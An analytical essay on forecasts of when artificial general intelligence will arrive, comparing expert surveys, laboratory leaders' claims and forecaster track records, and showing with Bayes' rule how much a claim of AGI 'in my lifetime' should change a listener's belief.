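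A poll in Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) gives a different impression. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, whose forecasts split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts 63 respondents and gives a median of 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005.

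The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suggests that some people who would have said 35 rounded up to 50. If everyone chose the nearest option, the true median was at least 35 years, still later than all six public statements, but it could have been below 35 if people chose 50 for anything above 20.

Timing may explain part of the difference, since Simon and Minsky spoke in the 1960s and the computer scientists in the poll had seen several more years of slow progress. Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the beginning. But by 1972 most were not predicting human-level AI within 20 years, which a history of the field based only on famous quotations would leave out.

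### Whether experts and laymen give the same dates

Armstrong and Sotala claimed in 2012 that experts and laymen gave the same dates for AGI, in which case it would hardly matter who makes a forecast. They compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones, and the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical.

Armstrong and Sotala's expert labels were wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had eight columns for how people had arrived at their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", contained exactly 62 entries. This column appears to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have mistaken it for a list of experts, and both accepted the correction.

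An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore be classed as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and justified them in different ways.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with AI Impacts' edited dataset, which sorts people by their field. AI Impacts published his figures:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
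|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, with people outside the field giving the latest dates. But the percentages for "others" are consistent with a group of only eight people, so one person shifts the result by 12 or 13 points. The table also doesn't show which group is more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had acknowledged that experts might be more accurate even if both groups' dates looked the same.

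Two of their other arguments don't depend on the mislabelled column. Predictions by people in the field often differ by 50 years or more, and AGI forecasters get no feedback to learn from. Their argument that recent predictions are suspect because they resemble failed ones is weaker.

AI Impacts objects that predictions with short deadlines fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. So if the failed predictions have a similar mix of timeframes to the whole set, recent forecasters are probably behaving differently from earlier ones. AI Impacts considers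 AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

### Laboratory leaders and the LEAP panel

The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, summarising LEAP's first report, puts the industry leaders' dates for human-level AI at 2026 to 2029. Those dates are 21 to 24 years before the LEAP experts' median of 2050. The experts' overall probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, 28 to 31 years after the leaders' dates.

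Some of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of date. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". That is the early end of a range. If Amodei meant a chance of about 10 per cent, we should compare 2026 with the year in which the LEAP experts reach 10 per cent. That year is about 2032 if we spread their probability evenly up to 2039, which would make the gap about six years.

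Some of the original evidence for the gap was also faulty. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the leaders' claims with a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but that figure was the experts' forecast of how the panel would vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that many respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. Job forecasts offer a better comparison. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20 per cent. Both forecasts could be right only if the job losses fell mainly on other workers, so the two groups seem to disagree about more than the meaning of AGI.

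### A survey of people worried about AI

Pooled forecasts can also give an early date. In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) asked attendees when AGI would be 50 per cent likely. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. Their median was 2033, the middle half ranged from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25 per cent chance, the median for that date was 2030.

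The summit's median date for AGI was 17 years earlier than LEAP's 2050, even though its definition should have made the date later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. That includes physical jobs, which LEAP leaves out. One attendee said that a question about computer jobs alone would have brought their dates forward by one to three years.

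The most likely explanation for the narrow range of answers is the choice of attendees, so the range may reflect who was invited more than how predictable AGI is. The blogger titotal commented under the post that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit. Another commenter guessed that the people invited represented only about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the summit had selected for a particular outlook but thought the effect was smaller than the critic did.

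### Different definitions

Shane Legg of DeepMind gives separate forecasts for two levels of AGI, so each can be compared with survey forecasts for a similar level. The table shows his December 2025 definitions and dates beside those of the surveys.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, "minimal AGI" | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | 2028 |
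| LEAP experts | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 2057 |
| Legg, full AGI | Exceptional achievements too, such as new scientific theories | 2031 to 2034 |
| Summit attendees | More than 90 per cent of all jobs, including physical ones | 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

LEAP's definition of AGI is more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI and probably less demanding than his full AGI, so his date on LEAP's definition would fall somewhere between 2028 and 2034. Matching the definitions therefore reduces the 29-year gap between him and the panel by at most six years. This is approximate because it adds his estimate of three to six years between minimal and full AGI to a median date. LEAP also requires a commercial product that most of the panel recognises as AGI, which could take another few years, but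 the gap would still be well over a decade.

The last two rows support the same conclusion. The summit's definition of AGI closely resembles the AI Impacts survey's definition of full automation, except that it requires automating more than 90 per cent of jobs rather than all of them. Automating the last tenth might take a long time, but that alone seems far from enough to explain the 65-year gap between the two rows.

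Researchers could test this cause by giving half of a panel Legg's definition and the other half LEAP's. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would show how many years the wording accounts for. Researchers could also ask laboratory leaders the LEAP question word for word.

### Self-selection

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies developing them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same argument about the whole field. In public statements since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among 13 AGI researchers and 2051 among 16 other AI researchers. But people who work on AGI may also know more about it, so the 18-year gap may not be entirely due to bias.

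*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013. The poll asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90 per cent in a group from the AGI research community and 50 per cent in a group called TOP100, which the pollsters counted among the technical groups. Different definitions can't easily explain the gap, because every group answered the same question.

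There is also evidence against a large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If optimism drew people into AI, we would expect the computer scientists to predict faster progress than the economists. People outside the field can also expect AGI very soon. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

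Even within a single profession, public statements can differ from the aggregate forecast because researchers choose whether to speak publicly. Among 100 hypothetical researchers, 25 expect AGI in 2030, 25 in 2040, 25 in 2050 and 25 in 2070, so the median forecast is 2045. If ten of the first group speak publicly, five of the second, two of the third and one of the last, the median forecast among speakers is 2030. That is 15 years earlier than the median for all 100, even though every speaker is honest.

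A researcher could test whether people who expect AGI sooner are more likely to speak publicly by checking, with permission, which respondents to an anonymous survey had also made public forecasts. If those respondents gave earlier dates in the survey than the others, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap between public statements and aggregated forecasts. Testing whether people who expect AGI sooner are also more likely to enter the field would take longer, because someone would have to ask students for their forecasts before they chose a career and then follow them for years.

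### Private information

Laboratory leaders see new models before anyone else, so they may know something that survey respondents don't, which would be a good reason to prefer their dates. But much of what they know becomes public when they release their models. By spring 2026, the LEAP panel had seen a year of releases since Barfield quoted Amodei, and its median was still 2050. Early access to models that were about to be released in March 2025 therefore can't explain most of the gap between the leaders' dates and the panel's, though knowledge of research plans that take several years to produce results might.

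*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which is not an AI laboratory, moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Demis Hassabis moved his dates in the same directions over the same period. The simpler explanation is that all three were reacting to the same public progress, though Hassabis may have had private reasons.

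To test properly whether private information explains the gap, researchers would ask laboratory staff and outsiders the same questions shortly before a major release and again afterwards. If it does, the outsiders' forecasts should move towards the staff's once the outsiders have used the new model. The researchers would have to question the same people both times, as LEAP does.

### Incentives

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher in Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". This pressure may lead company heads to name earlier dates in public than they privately believe. It can't explain the summit survey, whose respondents had no need to impress investors but still gave a median of 2033. Some of them may have wanted to make their cause look urgent, but the survey published no names, so individuals had less to gain from exaggerating.

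The cleanest test of whether incentives affect what laboratory heads say would be to ask them for the same forecast in public and anonymously. A later anonymous date would be evidence that incentives do affect it. However, there are so few heads of leading laboratories that they might not trust a promise of anonymity. Former employees who have sold their shares could be a second comparison group, if the researcher allows for the possibility that they left because they disagreed about AGI.

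Self-selection seems the strongest candidate to explain the years of difference that definitions don't account for. It can explain early forecasts at the summit as well as in the laboratories, and a gap appeared in the older data long before AI companies were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody has yet run the tests that would distinguish the effect of self-selection from that of incentives.

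### When a lifetime claim agrees with the surveys

A leader who says "AGI by 2029" disagrees sharply with the LEAP experts, whose forecast implies about a 5 per cent chance of that if their probability is spread evenly across years. "AGI in my lifetime" can be consistent with the same forecast, depending on the speaker's age. At average American death rates, the forecast implies a better than even chance that a speaker up to their late forties will live to see AGI. That includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is 41, while the chance for Hassabis, who is 50, is slightly below one half.

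The age limit depends on which aggregated forecast we choose. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 put high-level machine intelligence at 2042, which would support a lifetime claim by people up to about 60, assuming the remaining probability is spread thinly over later decades. On the summit's median of 2033, a 70-year-old could make the claim too. But the same AI Impacts survey put full automation of labour at 2098, and on that forecast even a baby born this year has only about a 50% chance of living to see it.

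A 70-year-old who says AGI will arrive "in my lifetime" disagrees with the LEAP experts. The same claim from a 30-year-old is compatible with both the laboratory leaders' dates and the panel's median, even though these are more than 20 years apart.

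## How much a single prediction should change a belief

People who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can all predict that it will arrive within a person's lifetime, so a listener learns little about the date from hearing one more person say so. The listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much that prediction should change their estimate.

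### The arithmetic of one statement

The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 60 per cent gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if the claim is false)

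Suppose a listener gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving within 40 years. A speaker in her early forties, who can expect to live about 40 more years, says it will come in her lifetime. The listener thinks there was a 0.9 chance that she would say so if AGI really is coming within 40 years, and a 0.75 chance if it isn't. The listener therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 divided by 0.75, or 1.2. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.8, and the listener's belief rises to 1.8 divided by 2.8, or about 64 per cent.

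Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, AGI arrives in time in 60, and the speaker makes her claim in 54 of those. In the other 40, AGI does not arrive in time, and she makes her claim in 30. She is therefore right in 54 of the 84 situations where she makes the claim, or 64 per cent.

The figure for a false claim is as high as 0.75 because the speaker can't see the future. Her forecast depends on today's AI systems, her own temperament and what her colleagues think, most of which would be the same whether AGI is 30 years away or 60. How confident she sounds makes no difference unless she would sound less confident if AGI were further off.

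The listener's belief should change more if the interviewer asks and she declines to make the claim than if she makes it. When she declines, the listener is in one of the other 16 cases, and AGI arrives in time in only six of them. The listener's belief should then fall from 60 to about 38 per cent, because enthusiasts so rarely decline to make the claim.

### When a sceptic changes his mind

Now suppose the speaker has said "not in my lifetime" for 20 years and then reverses his prediction. The listener might give that reversal a 30 per cent chance if AGI is coming within 40 years and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. The reversal is three times as likely in the first case, so the listener's belief in AGI within 40 years rises from 60 to 82 per cent. The table adds two other speakers, and a second listener who starts at 10 per cent.

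| Speaker | Chance of the claim if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief, from 60% | Belief, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who would say it regardless | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 60% | 10% |
| Enthusiast | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 64% | 12% |
| Former sceptic who follows fashion | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 69% | 14% |
| Former sceptic who rarely changes his mind | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 82% | 25% |

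All these numbers are invented, and a listener can reach any conclusion by picking numbers to suit it. The numbers can still help two people find out what they disagree about. If one person thinks a sceptic's reversal is strong evidence and the other thinks it is no evidence, they can ask each other how often sceptics change their minds when nothing important has happened.

Listeners also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the sceptic changed his mind because a new model impressed him, and the listener had already raised her own estimate after using that model. She should then ask how likely he was to change his mind given a model that good. If nearly every sceptic would have done so, his announcement adds almost nothing to what she knew.

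### Why twenty forecasters may be worth two

If 20 enthusiasts independently make the same claim, and each claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 38, which raises a belief from 60 per cent to 98 per cent. But if 19 of them are repeating the twentieth, the combined ratio is still 1.2, and the belief rises only to 64 per cent.

Averaging forecast dates partly cancels out forecasters' errors, because some guess too early and others too late. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 20 years and the errors are independent, the error in the average of 20 forecasts has a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share.

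Statisticians measure how far errors go together by their correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Call the variance of each person's error v, and suppose every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the average of n forecasts is then v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. For m independent forecasters it would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

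m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 forecasters and a correlation r of 0.5, m is 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9. The standard deviation of their average error is then 14.5 years rather than 4.5. Adding forecasters barely reduces this, because m can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 here. The last column below uses 2,778 forecasters, the number who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasters are worth | 2,778 forecasters are worth |
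|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2,778 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, but it is unlikely to be low, because AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and listen to one another's talks. Forecasts from a second group with different sources can therefore add more information than forecasts from thousands more AI researchers.

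The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If everyone's date is ten years too early, the average is too, however many people take part. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities moved the combined date 17 years earlier, and a larger sample would not have shown which format was more accurate.

### The records of individual forecasters

The best-known study of individual forecasters is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts, mostly about the next one, three or five years. The popular version of his result, as given on a Long Now Foundation page about one of his talks, is that the pundits we all listen to are no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

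Tetlock found that experts predicted political events better than chance, but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields or a simple rule that extended past frequencies. Their accuracy fell as the events got further away. He also found that experts whom the media often consulted tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. One likely reason is that journalists want a clear and confident story, and the experts who can supply one often apply a single big idea to everything. Because this finding comes from politics, it is a reason to give a famous AI researcher's forecast no extra weight for fame, but not a reason to assume the forecast is wrong.

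A few of Tetlock's questions looked much further ahead, and these are the closest match to lifetime claims. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders.

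Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

| Subject | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
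|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an event more than a 50 per cent chance, it failed to happen 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. Specialist knowledge did not help with forecasts about borders, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, and it helped most with the 25-year forecasts, though each extra forecaster added less than the one before.

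The study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But it included only 15 proliferation specialists, who had to answer for about one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly and whose causes are fairly well understood, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AGI has never happened before and AI changes quickly, so expertise may help less in forecasting AGI than it did with nuclear weapons.

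They found that most people who gave an event at least a 10 per cent chance within five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than a constant risk would imply. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each five-year period, provided it has not arrived already, the chance over 40 years is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. A person could therefore say "probably not in my lifetime" while giving a five-year estimate that implies the opposite if the risk is constant.

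People who predict technology for a living seem to have a worse record. The blogger Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. He counted 10 per cent of Patrick Dixon's predictions as accurate, 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's and 3 per cent of Michio Kaku's. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

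In 2001 Kurzweil told his readers that most of them would probably live to see the singularity. He based this on a prediction that failed, which was that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He said life expectancy was then rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the gain at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for the medical breakthrough from 2011 to 2029.

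For contrast, Luu looked at people who had done better, scoring the programmer Steve Yegge at 50 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 per cent. Caplan earned his score mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. The accurate forecasters tended to know their subject in depth and learn from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas everywhere. But Luu chose the good forecasters from memory, after everyone on the independent list had done badly, so he may have remembered people who happened to fit that description.

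Grades like these also depend heavily on the grader. Kurzweil's admirers say he got 86 per cent of his predictions right, while Luu graded the same list at 7 per cent. Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* is more favourable to the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He points out that nobody knows what to compare a futurist's record with. Getting half right would be poor for predictions that the sun will rise but remarkable for predictions of inventions that nobody else expected. A reply to Luu, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, also objects to his way of judging records. At most, readers can safely conclude that a reputation for accurate long-range prediction needs checking against the original wording.

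### What a lifetime claim leaves out

A claim that AGI will arrive within a person's lifetime is harder to grade than most of Kurzweil's predictions, partly because it gives no probability. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 per cent, and was startled to learn that a reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

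People still use the phrase. In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said he was trying to convey "a really serious possibility" that AI would lead to disaster. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) quotes him explaining that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. That 10 per cent is half the lowest figure that Kent heard. Hinton added that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, so his percentages may be more emphasis than measurement.

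The statement "AGI will come in my lifetime" doesn't specify how likely the speaker thinks this is. A listener who takes it to mean 95 per cent when the speaker meant 55 will give the claim far too much weight.

Vague wording is a common fault in long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a post that quotes the study, reports that very little can be learned from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge, the information needed to check others was hard to find, and few included a degree of confidence. Some were clear enough to check against data, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was slightly higher than the census estimate. No comparable figure exists for AGI, and people who predict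 it "in my lifetime" rarely say who would decide whether it had arrived.

Forecasters also need to find out that they were wrong while they can still learn from it. On 13 December 2024, a forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered answers to 11 questions about AI at the end of 2025. A year later, she could correct for having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. A 40-year-old who predicts AGI within their lifetime may wait 40 years to learn whether they were right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and concluded that expert judgement about AI timelines is generally poor, as one would expect from people who almost never get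 such feedback.

Listeners hear only some of the claims that people make. Suppose 20 prominent sceptics each have a 30 per cent chance of changing their minds this year if AGI is coming within 40 years, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. A listener who picked one of them in advance and saw that person change would have evidence that is three times as likely in the first case as in the second. But if newspapers report any reversal and ignore the sceptics who stay put, the listener will read about at least one reversal with a probability of 99.9 per cent in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. That evidence is only 1.14 times as likely in the first case, and would raise a belief of 60 per cent to 63 per cent.

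The same selection affects lists of predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but notes that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd compared forecasts by experts and the public with events and found that most had underestimated progress. The two results are compatible if people who volunteer predictions expect more progress than people who are asked for them.

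Reporters can also make a forecast more dramatic than it was. In November 2026 Paul Christiano said he saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, a Romanian report based on an article in *The Telegraph*, attributes the warning to Hinton in its headline and opens by stating that a superintelligent AI will take over within three years and kill people unless someone stops it. Someone who read only the headline and first sentence would credit the wrong person and mistake a high risk for a near certainty.

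### When one person deserves more weight

One person can forecast better than a crowd when the crowd shares a false assumption and that person sees the mistake. When Rutherford said that nobody would extract energy from atoms, averaging his view with those of his colleagues would have made the error seem better supported. Szilard's forecast was better because he had thought of a mechanism the others had missed.

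It is hard to know in advance which forecaster will be right, as Szilard was. Over 5 or 25 years, a few individuals in the 25-year study beat the best method of pooling forecasts, but none did when Tetlock and colleagues combined everyone's answers across all the time frames. Some of those who beat it over a single period may have been lucky.

Some signs of forecasting skill are visible before a prediction can be checked. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the best performers in a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run. They knew more about politics than the other participants, scored higher on intelligence tests, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and revising their forecasts. Someone who has not revised an AGI date in 20 years of rapid change lacks at least one of these traits, unless events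 went as he expected.

A forecaster's reasons can matter more than any of this, because a listener can examine them. If a researcher says that AGI needs long-term memory and explains how her team has just achieved it, the listener no longer has to guess whether she would have made the claim anyway. But reasons persuade people less often than one might hope. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

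A claim is more likely to be sincere if making it could lose the speaker money. If a founder who is raising money told investors that AGI was 30 years away, he would probably mean it, because the claim could discourage them from investing. A bet at fair odds works similarly, since a person who doesn't believe a claim can expect to lose money by backing it. But the financial risk is evidence only that the speaker believes the claim, and he can still be mistaken.

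### Geoffrey Hinton's shorter timeline

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 has most of the features that should give a prediction weight. In May he left Google and told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. Days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He was 75, and on his old view he would have been at least 105 when it arrived, so he had gone from expecting it after his death to thinking he would quite possibly live to see it.

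He had a reason that other people could assess, which was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things at the same time and then share all of it, as human brains can't. He also changed his earlier opinion with no obvious commercial advantage. According to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), he resigned to speak openly about the dangers. He probably gave up less by doing so than a mid-career researcher would have.

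Hinton's record of dated forecasts is less impressive. In 2016 he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and he has since admitted that this was premature, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. Regulators have approved more than 250 AI tools for reading medical images, but Hinton now expects doctors and AI to work together for quite a while. He showed good judgement about which methods would work when he backed neural networks despite doubts from much of his field, but the radiology forecast shows that he can expect their effects too early.

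Suppose that in May 2023 a listener gave smarter-than-human AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, the end of Hinton's range. She might think Hinton had a 40 per cent chance of changing his mind if it was coming by then and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't. His change of mind is then twice as likely in the first case, so her belief rises to 57 per cent. If she had already raised her own estimate after trying GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, she might put the second figure at 30 per cent, and her belief would rise only to 47 per cent. To avoid repeating the newspapers' mistake of counting only the laureate who changed his mind, she should also consider Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and remained a sceptic.

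In late 2024, Hinton said most experts thought that AI smarter than people would "probably" arrive within 20 years, Magyar Nemzet reports. AI Impacts was surveying researchers that same month, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042, so "probably" was fair if it meant slightly more than half.

In November 2026 he gave a range of three to ten years, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. His 2023 range was 2028 to 2043 and the new one is 2029 to 2036, so the latest date is seven years earlier and the earliest is one year later. This is a smaller change than a reader would expect from the news coverage, which presents the new range as a much more urgent warning.

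He has also explained what changed his mind this time. In a television interview translated in Guancha's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he says he used to expect superintelligence in 10 or 20 years, but people inside the big technology companies have told him they fear it could come within the next few. He told *The Telegraph* that he had been warning of AI smarter than people within ten years, then heard at Christiano's lectures that it might take 18 months. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report, quotes him as saying he now thinks the moment is very close.

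A listener who has already considered the views of Christiano and the laboratory staff should therefore change their belief very little when Hinton agrees. His 2023 revision rested mainly on his own understanding of how neural networks learn, while the newer one rests partly on theirs. His agreement is some evidence, because it shows that a well-qualified person found their arguments convincing, but it is far weaker evidence than an independent forecast.

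Jensen Huang goes much further, saying that all of Hinton's predictions have proved wrong. He said this in an autumn 2026 interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein, described in the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika. Hinton's radiology forecast did fail, but his 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI can't yet have proved too early, because the earliest date it gave is 2028. Huang himself had announced in September that AGI had arrived. If he is right, and if AGI means AI smarter than people, Hinton's 2023 forecast put the date too late.

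## How lifetime claims are used in arguments and decisions

People who say that AGI will arrive within a lifetime often want their listeners to prepare for it, invest in it or rethink their pensions, while those who say it won't may want them to worry about something else. The forecast is only one premise of either argument, and speakers often leave the others unstated.

### Preparing decades ahead

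Stuart Russell argues for preparing early with a story in *Human Compatible*, which TIME retells in a profile of him. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The argument behind the story is that AGI may arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive, that it could do enormous harm if the world isn't ready, and that preparing takes decades, so people should start now. Counting from the book's publication in 2019, the aliens would land between 2049 and 2069. That range still fits the LEAP experts' forecast, but not the laboratory heads' forecasts.

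Russell's aliens are certain to arrive, but the argument holds even if there is only a modest chance that they will. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that people should take AGI seriously even if it comes much later than the lab heads expect. If there were only "a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030", he said, "we'd put some time into planning for it".

Suppose preparing costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AGI arrives within 40 years, but would achieve nothing otherwise. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in that time is above 10 per cent. On the LEAP figures, the chance is about 61 per cent. A sceptic who expects AGI after 2100, but allows a 15 per cent chance that it comes within 40 years, should prepare too, even though his median date is decades later than the panel's. To reject the argument, he would have to put the chance below 10 per cent or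 show that the preparations wouldn't work.

A later median doesn't necessarily make it safer to wait, either. If preparations take 25 years, the chance that AGI arrives before they are complete depends on when they start:

| Forecast | Start in 2026 | Start in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 41% | 55% |
| The same forecast with every date 20 years later | 8% | 24% |

Someone with the later forecast faces a much smaller risk overall, but a ten-year delay adds slightly more to it.

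The comparison with aliens has limits, because people are building AGI and could slow down, whereas nobody can call off an alien fleet. Russell and more than 30,000 others signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He told TIME that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of that month, meaning that people had begun to respond.

People also don't know yet what AGI will look like, so some early work may prove useless. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, especially in the first weeks or months. If he is right, decades of early work may achieve less than a short pause once the system is built. But a pause also needs preparation, because someone must have the authority to order it and the means to check that companies obey.

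This argument depends little on whether AGI will arrive within a lifetime. Russell told TIME that what matters is whether general-purpose AI arrives before people discover how to make it safe, and he had come to think it much more likely that the AI would come first. If preparing took 150 years, people would have to start now even if AGI were to arrive after their lifetimes.

### Leaving AGI for later

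The opposite argument is that AGI won't come in our lifetime, so attention belongs elsewhere. Kristian Kersting, the Darmstadt researcher, came close to this argument when he told Barfield that he could understand fears of an uncontrollable AI, but thought human intelligence so outstanding that computers would need "a long time, if ever" to match it. He was far more concerned about harm from existing AI, such as discrimination.

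Kersting's priorities could be right no matter when AGI arrives. Discrimination is happening now, and people have some idea of how to reduce it. Someone who expects AGI in ten years could still choose to work on discrimination, on the grounds that nobody knows what would make AGI safer.

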